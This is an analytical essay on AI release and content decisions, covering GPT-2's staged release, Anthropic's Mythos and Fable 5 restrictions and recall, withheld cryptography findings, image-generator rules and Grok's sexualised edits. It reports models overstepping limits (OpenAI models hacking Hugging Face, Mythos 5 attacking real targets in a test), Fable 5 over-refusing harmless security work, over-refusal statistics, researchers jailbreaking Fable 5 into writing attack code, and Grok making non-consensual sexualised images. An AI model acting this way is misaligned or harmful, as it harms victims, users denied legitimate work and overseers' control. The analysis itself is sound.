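AI also affects firms that don't use it. In an invented example, 100 firms adopt AI and each hires 10 fewer graduates than it would have, while 100 other firms each hire 5 more because those graduates are available. The two groups then differ by 15 hires per firm, but average hiring across all 200 firms has fallen by only 2.5. The comparison can also understate the effect if firms without AI stop hiring because they expect to adopt it next year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite both problems, along with poor measurement of who uses AI, as reasons why comparing adopters with other firms isn't yet reliable.

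Comparing occupations by their exposure to AI avoids some of this, since a firm's choices don't change how exposed an occupation is. But it can show only whether AI affected some occupations more than others. If AI reduced the hiring of young people equally in every occupation, the comparison would show no effect.

Someone has to set aside a comparison group before the technology spreads. Because Velez and colleagues randomly assigned who would get the altered chatbot, they could measure an effect as small as 1 point, though not precisely. Randomly assigning individuals wouldn't be enough to measure effects on jobs, because graduates compete for the same positions. A developer or government would have to introduce the technology in some randomly chosen regions a year or two before others, and firms in the later regions would have to be unable to get it elsewhere. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to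 most of the world at the same time, so economists have had to rely on comparisons between occupations.

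## Models withheld, released and recalled

A developer decides only once whether to release a particular model, so there is no comparison group to show what would have happened after the opposite decision. People can still compare what the decision-makers feared, how good their evidence was and what happened afterwards. The table covers three decisions by developers and one by the US government.

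| Decision | Feared harm | Evidence at the time | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI holds back the larger versions of GPT-2 (February 2019) | Mass disinformation, impersonation, abuse | Convincing samples of text | Full release after nine months, no strong evidence of misuse |
| Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview to chosen defenders (April 2026) | Cheap attacks on important software | Real flaws and working attacks | Thousands of flaws reported, far fewer known repairs |
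| The US government restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Hostile users getting round the safeguards | A report of one way round them | Access restored on July 1 with a stricter filter |
| Anthropic and OpenAI withhold their methods for weakening some cryptography (December 2026) | Attacks on systems in current use | The weaknesses themselves | Too early to tell |

### GPT-2's nine months

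OpenAI had trained four versions of GPT-2 when it announced the model in February 2019, but it published only the smallest. It feared that people would use the larger ones to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It published the second version in May, the third in August and the largest in November.

OpenAI had little evidence for this fear beyond the quality of GPT-2's text. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) write in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the company thought the model could make disinformation campaigns cheaper but was unsure how best to describe the risk.

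In economic models of beta testing, a developer limits how many people use a system. OpenAI instead limited the system's capability. Anyone could download each version, and OpenAI could not recall it, but a mistake with a small version would presumably have done less damage than the same mistake with the full one. However, releasing a small model does not reveal harms that only a larger one can cause.

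OpenAI used the delay to gather evidence. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The second-smallest version scored 6.07, the next size up 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small difference between the last two made it more inclined to release the full model. But its main worry had been how cheaply people could produce false text in bulk, which a credibility score doesn't measure.

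The company also watched websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. People there discussed misusing GPT-2, but Solaiman and colleagues found no sign that anyone was writing code to do it, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. They think press coverage of the announcement had prompted the discussion, so OpenAI's warning may have created some of the interest in misuse.

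In November, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse but acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat. Intelligence agencies and sophisticated criminals would have been the hardest to observe. Watching hostile forums was also unlikely to catch someone like the Harvard student who used GPT-2 to write comments for Idaho's Medicaid consultation.

The delay kept the capability scarce for only part of the nine months. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though nobody had yet published a full-size model. By November, other developers had released larger models. OpenAI kept to its plan anyway, to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

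Some people saw the delay as needless caution. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* quotes the engineer Chip Huyen, who thought in 2019 that a staged release wasn't particularly useful for work that others could replicate so easily, but might set a precedent. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the delay more favourably, as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

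Software for detecting machine-written text wasn't accurate enough to have prevented the harm, though it is the obvious candidate among the things people prepared during those nine months. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, while the company thought a system in real use might need 99.9% accuracy or more. To use invented figures, suppose that 1 article in 1,000 is machine-written and the detector also wrongly flags 5% of genuine articles. Among a million articles, it would catch 950 machine-written ones and flag about 50,000 genuine ones, so 98% of its alarms would be false.

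Defenses had therefore improved little between February and November, yet the feared wave of disinformation didn't come even after anyone could download the full model. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI had overestimated the danger of GPT-2. People may have become warier of what they read, as OpenAI hoped, but that alone is unlikely to have prevented a disaster.

The mistake did little harm, though, because people still had the smaller versions, which they used for finishing lines of code and correcting grammar. The delay also let OpenAI practise sharing a model with outside researchers under a legal agreement. It was probably worthwhile as preparation for a more dangerous model, but people would have lost much more if every model that writes well had been delayed.

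Practicing a staged release doesn't guarantee that the next one will work. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that in 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only on hosted servers, and that someone leaked the weights 12 days later.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic had much better evidence when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old bug that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in FFmpeg, a media library, although an automated testing tool had run the faulty line of code five million times.

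The model could also turn flaws into working attacks, which matters more for the decision to withhold it. In a test using flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working attacks. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced two in several hundred attempts.

Anthropic gave about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, access to Mythos so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar model. It called this Project Glasswing and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. It planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model first, and to offer models as capable as Mythos to the public only once the safeguards were good enough.

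The flaws proved that the capability was real, but not how many attackers would use it or how quickly defenders would respond. Giving the model to defenders first was a reasonable response to that uncertainty because it excluded most of the likely misusers while keeping much of the benefit that a complete ban would have lost.

Willison (2026), a software developer, defends the decision in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, though he notes that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to generate publicity. He found the OpenBSD repair in the project's public records and confirmed that the surrounding code was 27 years old. He also quotes maintainers of Linux and curl (a tool for transferring data), who had recently noticed AI-written security reports improve from mostly worthless to often very good.

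The security expert Bruce Schneier is more divided. In *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, he calls the restriction the kind of responsible disclosure that security researchers have long urged. But he objects that Anthropic published its successes without the rate of false alarms, and that a private company was deciding by itself which infrastructure to defend first. He also worries that an attacker with specialist knowledge could use the model to probe medical devices and industrial control systems, even though the model might handle these badly on its own.

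Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) later reported a check of 1,752 open-source flaws that the model had rated high or critical. The reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were that serious, so the model's ratings often overstated severity. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would get access, including some in power, water and healthcare.

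Schneier also questioned the marginal risk. The security company Aisle had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, public models. By June, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) flatly denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He may be right about some kinds of flaw, but Aisle was looking for flaws that had already been published, which are easier to find. Outside evidence also suggests a real advance. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, found and fixed 271 flaws while testing it. Anthropic's case for restricting access depended mostly on the model's ability to carry out attacks, not find flaws, so Aisle's result does less to undermine it.

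### Fable 5's release and recall

On June 2, Anthropic said that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. On June 9, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 shares an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a possibly dangerous request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

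In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI companies, sees a familiar routine of "scare, hype, release", which some of the same people used at OpenAI for GPT-2. He points out that the world had not ended and that Anthropic's valuation had risen in the meantime. The timing does look bad for Anthropic, although the company says it doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before the launch.

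The model Anthropic released to the public refused most security work, including much that was harmless. Its release is therefore weak evidence that the unrestricted model, which Anthropic had called dangerous, would have been safe. A warning can also be true even if the company that gave it profits from it.

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality quickly, so it switched the models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report in which outside researchers bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating an attack.

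Testers had spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour. Anthropic had said when it released Fable 5 that narrower jailbreaks were likely, so the report was not very surprising. The government needed to know how much the reported method added to what attackers could already do.

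Anthropic said the capability added nothing. In its tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in that result, but anyone with access to those models and the report could repeat the test. The government's order gave no details of its concern, so outsiders can weigh only Anthropic's side.

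Cutting off access before investigating can make sense if an attack might come within days, and the provider of a closed model can easily restore access. Keeping the order in place for 18 days is harder to justify if the comparison with older models was as clear as Anthropic says. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that withdrawing a model over one narrow jailbreak would, as a general standard, stop nearly all new releases. This is convincing, because every safeguard in use has such weaknesses. A weakness in a safeguard should lead to a recall only if it gives attackers something they couldn't easily get elsewhere.

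The government may have known more than it published, or it may have had other motives; the public evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

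On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding, which makes Fable 5 less useful to programmers. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models Anthropic says could find the same flaws. Unless Opus 4.8 refuses them, the classifier probably prevented very little harm.

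The recall showed that a company can withdraw a closed model from everyone within hours. It also showed that a withdrawal can be imprecise, since an order aimed at foreigners cut off Americans too, along with defenders who were using Mythos 5 to secure their software. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that other countries learned they could lose American models without warning, and might turn to Chinese ones instead.

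Anthropic has since proposed that companies score jailbreaks on four points: how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work an attack still requires, and how easily others could discover the method. The first point measures marginal risk. If the government and Anthropic had agreed on such a scoring system beforehand, and someone other than the developer had applied it, they might have resolved the June dispute in days.

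### Attacks and repairs since April

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic by November, and attackers are known to have exploited two of them. One might expect attackers to have used more of the flaws Mythos Preview found if it had been as dangerous as Anthropic feared. Patrick Garrity, who did the counting, thinks the low number undermines the claim of danger.

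The count only slightly undermines the case that the capability would be harmful in other hands. Anthropic normally keeps a flaw secret until the software's makers have repaired it or had about 90 days to do so, so the catalogue mostly contains flaws that defenders learned of first. The catalogue would also miss an attacker who used a similar model to find a different flaw. The count is better evidence that Anthropic's disclosures haven't caused many attacks than that the capability would be harmless.

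Some of the clearest real harm has come from models doing things their operators didn't intend. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same month, Mythos 5 attacked real targets during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Limiting a model to trusted users doesn't prevent this kind of harm, since the institute was a trusted user.

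Whether Project Glasswing made good use of its head start depends on repairs. Outsiders can track repairs only in open-source software, whose maintainers are often volunteers. The figures in the table are Anthropic's counts.

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |
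| Share of reported flaws repaired | 6% | 12% |

VulnCheck gives a much lower figure of 0.6%, or 217 repairs among 37,966 findings, and calls it a staggering failure. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, compares this with Anthropic's data and finds that the 217 are only the flaws marked "fixed" in one public list. Anthropic's wider count is 629. Most of the 37,966 had also never been reported to a maintainer, so maintainers couldn't repair them. The 12% is a fairer figure, though still low.

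Between May and November, maintainers repaired about 530 flaws, or a little over three a day. At that rate, repairing the remaining 4,460 or so would take almost four years. The actual pace is probably somewhat faster, because Anthropic's count misses some repairs, and maintainers may fix the most serious flaws sooner. In May, the company said that high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

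Finding security flaws has become so easy that checking them is now the main difficulty. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had assessed, 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor. Anthropic says that 94.2% of its findings are real, but that figure covers only the roughly 17% that outside firms have checked. Some maintainers have asked the company to slow down. The capability wastes maintainers' time even when the people using it are trying to help, and no test of the model would have measured that harm.

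The large companies in Project Glasswing may have done better, because they can repair their own code. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July. That number comes from a survey of some partners and doesn't show how many flaws they fixed.

These results partly support the Stimson Center's argument that governments and companies should put more effort into repairing software and less into restricting models. The Center cites an estimate that open-weight models are six to nine months behind the best closed ones. If that lag is counted from April, a freely available equivalent of Mythos Preview would arrive between October 2026 and January 2027, when most of the reported open-source flaws would still be unrepaired.

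But even a nine-month restriction can be worthwhile if defenders use the time well, and Project Glasswing paid for some of the work that the Stimson Center wants. The centre accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of this kind. Its objection is stronger against permanent restrictions, under which a few companies and officials would decide who gets the best tools while the delay became less useful.

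### The cryptography findings

In July 2026, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find new attacks on two cryptographic methods and published the details. The attacks were on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither attack affected any system in use, so publication carried little risk.

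On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They say in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies told the US government first, named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They are strengthening the safeguards on their models to stop the models from helping people develop similar attacks.

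This is about as direct as evidence of harm can be before release. OpenAI had to imagine what people might do with GPT-2's text, but here the model's output, a method for attacking live systems, was itself dangerous. Nobody needed to estimate a rate of misuse to see that publishing it would be a bad idea.

The findings' implications for releasing the models are much less clear. The companies can keep these results secret and, if the safeguards work, still release a model that refuses to produce more. The weaknesses would also exist without the models, and defenders are better off knowing about them before attackers do. So the test that revealed a danger also produced a benefit, which a list of dangerous capabilities would leave out.

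Secrecy harms defenders less here than it would in Project Glasswing. A maintainer must know what is wrong with a program to fix it, but a bank can protect itself from these weaknesses without knowing where they are. It can switch to the newer post-quantum standards, which cryptographers built on different mathematics to resist quantum computers. Both companies have brought their own switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. But if the weaknesses affect encryption, switching might not stop someone from reading encrypted messages they have already recorded.

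The main drawback is that outsiders can't check how serious the problem is. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a cryptographer's blog, explained after the July results that anyone can verify a complete attack by running the code, but a method that only makes an attack faster takes expert review. Most experts can't do either check without the methods.

Official statements have been little help in judging how soon the danger will arrive. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" on December 2, but in a joint statement with two other agencies the same day, it found no immediate and widespread threat. Both can be true if the danger is serious but some way off. A hospital deciding how much to spend on switching early, however, needs to know how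 far off it is.

The methods may not stay secret for long. Two laboratories reached such results independently within months, which suggests that a third could, although the companies don't say whether they found the same weaknesses. More than five groups replicated GPT-2 within about six months of its announcement. Withholding the methods therefore gives organisations time to switch, as Project Glasswing allowed time for repairs, and its value depends on how many switch in that time.

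### Whether quiet means safety

A restriction that works can look needless afterwards because the harm it prevented never happened. GPT-2 is the easiest of these cases to judge because OpenAI eventually published the whole model without safeguards. That release tested the original fear, and little harm was apparent afterwards. Nobody has published an unrestricted version of Mythos Preview, so the lack of apparent harm since April is much weaker evidence about whether its restrictions are needed.

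Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that unrestricted access to a model would cause many attacks (the figures here are invented). If the developer releases it without restrictions, and a real danger would become visible 90% of the time, a year with no visible attacks should lower her estimate to about 9%. If the developer restricts access, and the restrictions would prevent or hide the attacks 90% of the time, the same year should lower her estimate only to about 47%. Marcus and Willison could therefore both reasonably keep most of their original opinions after a year with restricted access and no visible attacks.

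The known cases are also a biased sample. Developers announced the decisions about GPT-2 and Mythos Preview, and the press covered them heavily. A company that quietly shelves a model, or investigates a feared risk and finds it unfounded, may leave no public record. Even if historians agreed on who was right in each famous case, they couldn't tell from those cases how often such warnings are justified.

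A better test will come when someone releases an open-weight model with similar abilities. If attacks then increase sharply, that will support Anthropic's caution. If they don't, the capability may have been less dangerous than it seemed, or defenders may have fixed the most important flaws in time.

Comparing software whose makers got early access with software whose makers didn't would help to separate those explanations. But Anthropic chose its first partners because their software mattered most, which also makes that software attractive to attackers. When Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, it could have created a comparison group by admitting those of similar importance in random order over a few months, though some would then have waited longer for protection.

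## Image generators and rules on content

A developer that releases a model also has to decide what the model will refuse to make. With text or code, the harm often depends on what users do next, but a picture can hurt the person in it as soon as somebody else sees it. People also use image generators to make many pictures that are merely silly or in poor taste, so developers have to decide whether to forbid content that they only suspect would do harm.

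### DALL-E 2's ban on faces

According to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), the company began in July 2022 to invite a million people to use DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. OpenAI at first rejected uploaded photographs with realistic faces and attempts to imitate public figures. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people’s faces* (2022) explains that OpenAI wanted to prevent deepfakes.

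OpenAI lifted the ban on uploading faces that September. Nono.MA's *Editing photos with faces on DALL·E is back* (2022) reproduces OpenAI's message to users, in which the company credited an improved safety system and described what people wanted to do. Some wanted to try out hairstyles or change the background of family photographs, and filmmakers wanted to edit scenes with people in them. A reconstructive surgeon had been using DALL-E to help patients picture their results.

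Creative Bloq suspected that competition also mattered, since rivals such as Stable Diffusion had fewer restrictions. Many users had already found ways round the ban, for example by editing a face in sections. The terms of use still required users to get consent from anyone in a photograph they uploaded, but OpenAI had no practical way to check.

### Jang's case for looser rules

In March 2025, OpenAI added a much better image generator to GPT-4o and relaxed its rules again. Joanne Jang, who led the company's work on model behaviour, defended the change in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). She wanted to replace blanket refusals in sensitive areas with more precise rules against real-world harm.

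Her first reason is a version of the argument from dispersed knowledge. An AI company's employees can't foresee what people will make, and after each launch they discover uses that they never imagined or that seem obvious in hindsight. She concludes that they shouldn't be "the arbiters of what people should and shouldn't be allowed to create".

Jang's second reason is that it is unfair to make people justify small everyday pleasures against hypothetical worst cases. She says that she and her colleagues often caught themselves doing this by asking whether people really needed better memes when someone could use the same memes to hurt others. Her third reason is that people rarely notice what is lost by doing nothing. If a model refuses a request, the picture never exists and nobody misses it. Some people call such losses "invisible graveyards", a phrase Jang finds a bit morbid.

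The first reason alone doesn't favour permission, because employees can't foresee all the bad uses either. The second is more persuasive, at least for harms that really are hypothetical.

The rules were less permissive than the argument. DALL-E's safeguards had tried to block every picture of a public figure. With GPT-4o, users could depict adult public figures, and anyone who objected could join an opt-out list, so OpenAI didn't have to decide who was important enough to protect. On "offensive" content, Jang asked her colleagues whether their discomfort came from personal taste or from a real risk of harm. The model had been refusing requests to make a person look heavier or make someone's eyes look more Asian, which implied that something was wrong with being heavy or Asian. OpenAI also allowed swastikas and other hate symbols in educational or neutral contexts, as long as the image didn't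 clearly praise an extremist agenda.

OpenAI was more cautious about minors. *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), its safety report on the new generator, says that users couldn't edit uploaded photographs of children at launch. A classifier sorted uploads by whether they showed a real-looking adult or child, and OpenAI tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children. In a test, it recognised 97% of the children but mistook about one adult in five for a child, which would have prevented those adults from editing their own pictures.

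All three of Jang's reasons also apply to photographs of children. Parents would enjoy editing them and would find uses that OpenAI hadn't imagined, and few people would notice the loss if they couldn't. OpenAI accepted that loss because the possible harm was grave. It also kept its ban on erotic images and added safeguards against sexual deepfakes of anyone. In practice, the company allowed images by default, except where the harm was severe and already well known.

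OpenAI also had commercial reasons to relax its rules. The Decoder pointed to competition from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose Grok 3 model had almost no restrictions on images, and to political pressure in the United States against content moderation. Jang's argument could still be right, but a company has more reason to notice excessive refusals, which lose it customers, than images that harm the people they depict, who may not be customers.

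### Measuring the two mistakes

A content rule can fail by allowing a harmful image or by refusing a harmless one. Researchers call the second mistake over-refusal. Testers measure the first by writing requests designed to produce forbidden images and counting how many succeed. They measure over-refusal by counting refusals of requests that look suspicious but are harmless. *OVERT* (2025), the first large test of over-refusal in image generators, contains 4,600 harmless requests of this kind and 1,785 harmful ones. Models that were better at stopping the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones.

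OpenAI measured both for GPT-4o by comparing a system that had only filters on requests and finished images with one in which the chat model could also refuse to start generating an image.

| Test | Unsafe images, filters only | Unsafe images, with refusals | Over-refusal, filters only | Over-refusal, with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside red-teamers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Outside red-teamers, violent or hateful images only | 8.6% | 4.8% | 8.3% | 20.5% |
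| Outside red-teamers, erotic images only | 2.9% | 2.1% | 8.8% | 11.6% |
| Requests resembling real use | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

The extra refusals stopped about a third of the remaining unsafe images on the red-teamers' requests, but they also more than doubled over-refusal there. Both changes were tiny on requests resembling real use, presumably because most ordinary requests are far from breaking the content rules.

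Even a tiny change can affect many people. Suppose that 1 request in 100 is harmful (an invented figure) and that the percentages in the last row apply to harmful and harmless requests separately. Among a million requests, the extra refusals would stop about 30 harmful images and about 3,000 harmless ones. These refusals are worthwhile if a harmful image does at least 100 times as much damage as a harmless one does good. Because a sexual picture of a colleague easily meets that threshold and a slightly too bloody picture of a zombie doesn't, it makes sense to set a different strictness for each kind of content.

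OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports how often the system produced unsafe images but not how often it refused harmless requests. An unsafe image would have reached the user in 1.09% of requests designed to break the rules, and in 0.52% of the sexual requests among them. The percentages for sexual content are consistent with a set of 193 requests, so 0.52% is probably a single image, and the true rate could be nearly 3%. A generator that refused every request would score zero, so these figures don't show how much harmless use OpenAI gave up to achieve them.

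Developers can sometimes refuse fewer harmless requests without allowing more unsafe images. *SafeEditor* (2025) describes a system that edits the unsafe parts of a finished picture instead of rejecting it. The system refused fewer harmless requests than ordinary filters did. Rewriting the user's request works less well. *OVERT* found that it often changed what the user had asked for.

These tests also judge refusals by the developer's own rules. When DALL-E refused to draw a politician, it was following OpenAI's policy, so a test like this would have counted the refusal as correct. A low rate of over-refusal shows that a system applies its rules accurately, but the rules may still forbid too much, which was Jang's main complaint.

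### What each mistake hides

A developer that refuses requests for some kinds of pictures misses much of the evidence about whether its rule is worthwhile. It can count the refused requests, but it doesn't know what the pictures would have looked like or what people would have done with them. Users who learn the rule also stop asking, so a fall in requests doesn't necessarily mean that fewer people want those pictures.

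Developers can still detect some of the loss. OpenAI learned about the problems with hairstyles and film scenes from complaints, and some users wanted to edit faces so much that they did it piece by piece. Developers can also look at what people make with a less restricted rival. It would be better to relax a rule for a random tenth of users and compare their pictures and complaints with everyone else's. This seems fair enough for fantasy violence or crude cartoons, since the participants bear most of the risk.

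A developer that allows a kind of image can see what people make, but may still miss harm. OpenAI acknowledges that users may bully someone with a picture in a way that only the victim would recognise. The same edit making a man look heavier might be a joke he asked for or the latest in months of abuse by a classmate. A person in somebody else's picture may also never find out that it exists, whereas a user whose request fails knows and can complain or go elsewhere.

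Jang is right that developers undercount the benefits lost when they block content, but they also undercount the harm done by content they allow. Which error is larger must depend on the kind of content.

### Grok's image editing

The most important test of permissive rules so far came from xAI, which makes Grok and owns the social network X. In December 2025, xAI let users ask Grok's public account on X to edit photographs, and the account posted the results publicly.

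| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 4, 2025 | xAI launches Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "spicy" mode that can produce nudity |
| December 31, 2025 | Musk posts a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests surge |
| January 8, 2026 | X restricts Grok's image generation to paying users |
| January 12, 2026 | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opens an investigation |
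| Mid-January 2026 | X says Grok's public account will no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing |
| January 26, 2026 | The European Commission announces an investigation |
| December 2, 2026 | An EU ban on AI "nudification" systems takes effect |

In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, the New York Times reporters Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account in the nine days from December 31, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. They conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of these (41%) were sexualised images of women.

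The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, checked a random sample of 20,000 images from an eleven-day period and classed 65% as sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total. It found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000, with a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone. The Center counted images of anyone in swimwear or underwear as sexualised, and neither study could check consent, so some of the pictures may show users who edited their own photographs. Even if half of the Times's 1.8 million were harmless, 900,000 would remain. By comparison, MrDeepFakes, one of the largest forums for fake images of real people, hosted 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023.

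*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) explains that Grok's marginal risk was not low, even though "nudifying" apps already existed, because xAI had removed most of the effort and given every result an audience. Previously, an abuser had to find a tool, obtain a photograph of the victim, make the fake in private and then publish it somewhere else. On X, the photograph was often there already, and one public reply to it was enough to make the fake and publish it.

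Outsiders could also count the images within weeks because they were posted publicly. X's restrictions applied to Grok's public account, while Grok's app and website went on making sexual content in private, where nobody outside the company could count it. The restrictions probably prevented a lot of humiliation, but they made the remaining abuse harder to measure.

X's new limits didn't stop its Grok chatbot from producing sexualised images of real people. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes a test in which nine Reuters reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another after X had announced the limits. They asked Grok for sexualised or humiliating versions, though not for full nudity, and often said that the person hadn't agreed. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January, a drop that could be due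 to chance. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused every similar request. xAI replied only with "Legacy Media Lies".

Fontana and colleagues then studied about 50,000 public conversations from February 19 to March 27 in which Grok had made an image. About 3% of them included an intimate image of a real person made without that person's consent. This figure can't be compared with the earlier 65%, which covered any sexualised picture, but it shows that the abuse continued in public as well. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit fakes were still on the platform.

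Regulators opened cases quickly but have been slow to finish them. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) can end in a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue, but Ofcom had reached no finding by mid-October. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law* (2026) reports that the inquiry doesn't cover xAI because British law limits Ofcom's power to investigate images made by a standalone chatbot. The European Commission's investigation was also undecided in early December. Learning by doing made the harm widely known within days, but led to only partial correction.

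### Whether xAI could have known

xAI had specific warning. On August 14, 2025, fifteen consumer and child-safety groups wrote to American law enforcement about Grok Imagine. Their letter, Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI’s “Grok Imagine”* (2025), noted that the "spicy" option wasn't yet available for photographs of real people that users uploaded. Removing that limit, they wrote, would be a small choice that the company could make at any moment and "would unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes". The torrent came four and a half months later, through a different feature of Grok.

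Researchers and victims had also described this kind of abuse for years. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2021 study, based on interviews with 75 people, which found that sexual images made or shared without consent cause isolation, "social rupture" and "existential threat" as well as immediate distress. They also cite a 2024 audit of X. Within three weeks, X had removed none of the intimate images that researchers reported as non-consensual, but it quickly removed images that they reported as breaches of copyright. Anyone planning an image editor for X could have learned from the audit that victims would struggle to get pictures taken down.

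Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that X's three annual risk assessments under EU law never covered Grok, and that one of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She also cites press reports, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. She thinks xAI removed its guardrails or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. Outsiders can't easily verify the motive, but three rivals refused the same requests, so the necessary safeguards clearly existed.

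Nobody had predicted 3 million images, but a developer didn't need that number to decide whether to allow sexual edits of strangers' photographs. As with DeepNude, the app that removed women's clothes in photographs, the benefit is so small that almost any realistic amount of abuse outweighs it. The Grok case shows that xAI should have blocked this kind of edit, but not that image editing as a whole is net harmful, because people also use it for hairstyles and family pictures.

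It also barely weakens Jang's argument as OpenAI applied it. She objected to restrictions based on hypothetical harm, and this harm was long documented, with thousands of known victims. But a less careful company could easily borrow her language, since almost any developer can call a danger hypothetical before its own product has caused it. A better test is whether the harm has already occurred with similar tools, and whether the new product makes it easier to cause.

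### People who never agreed to the experiment

The economic case for learning by doing treats society as one decision-maker that accepts some early harm in return for knowledge. With image editors, the people who suffer that harm are often not the people who enjoy the product, and in many cases they don't use it at all. One woman, who hadn't signed up to test Grok, wrote to it on January 5 about a sexualised picture of herself, "I didn't give you my permission."

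In Fontana and colleagues' sample, about 81% of the people depicted appeared to be women or girls, and 23% were private individuals. An opt-out list like OpenAI's would have given these private individuals little protection, because they would have had to know about it before anyone abused their pictures, and the company would have had to recognise their faces in other people's uploads. An opt-out is reasonable for a president whom cartoonists have drawn for years, but a schoolteacher should not have to do the work of opting out.

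An image generator cannot check whether the person shown has consented, so the workable rule is to block all sexual edits of real people. Consenting adults lose fairly little from this rule.

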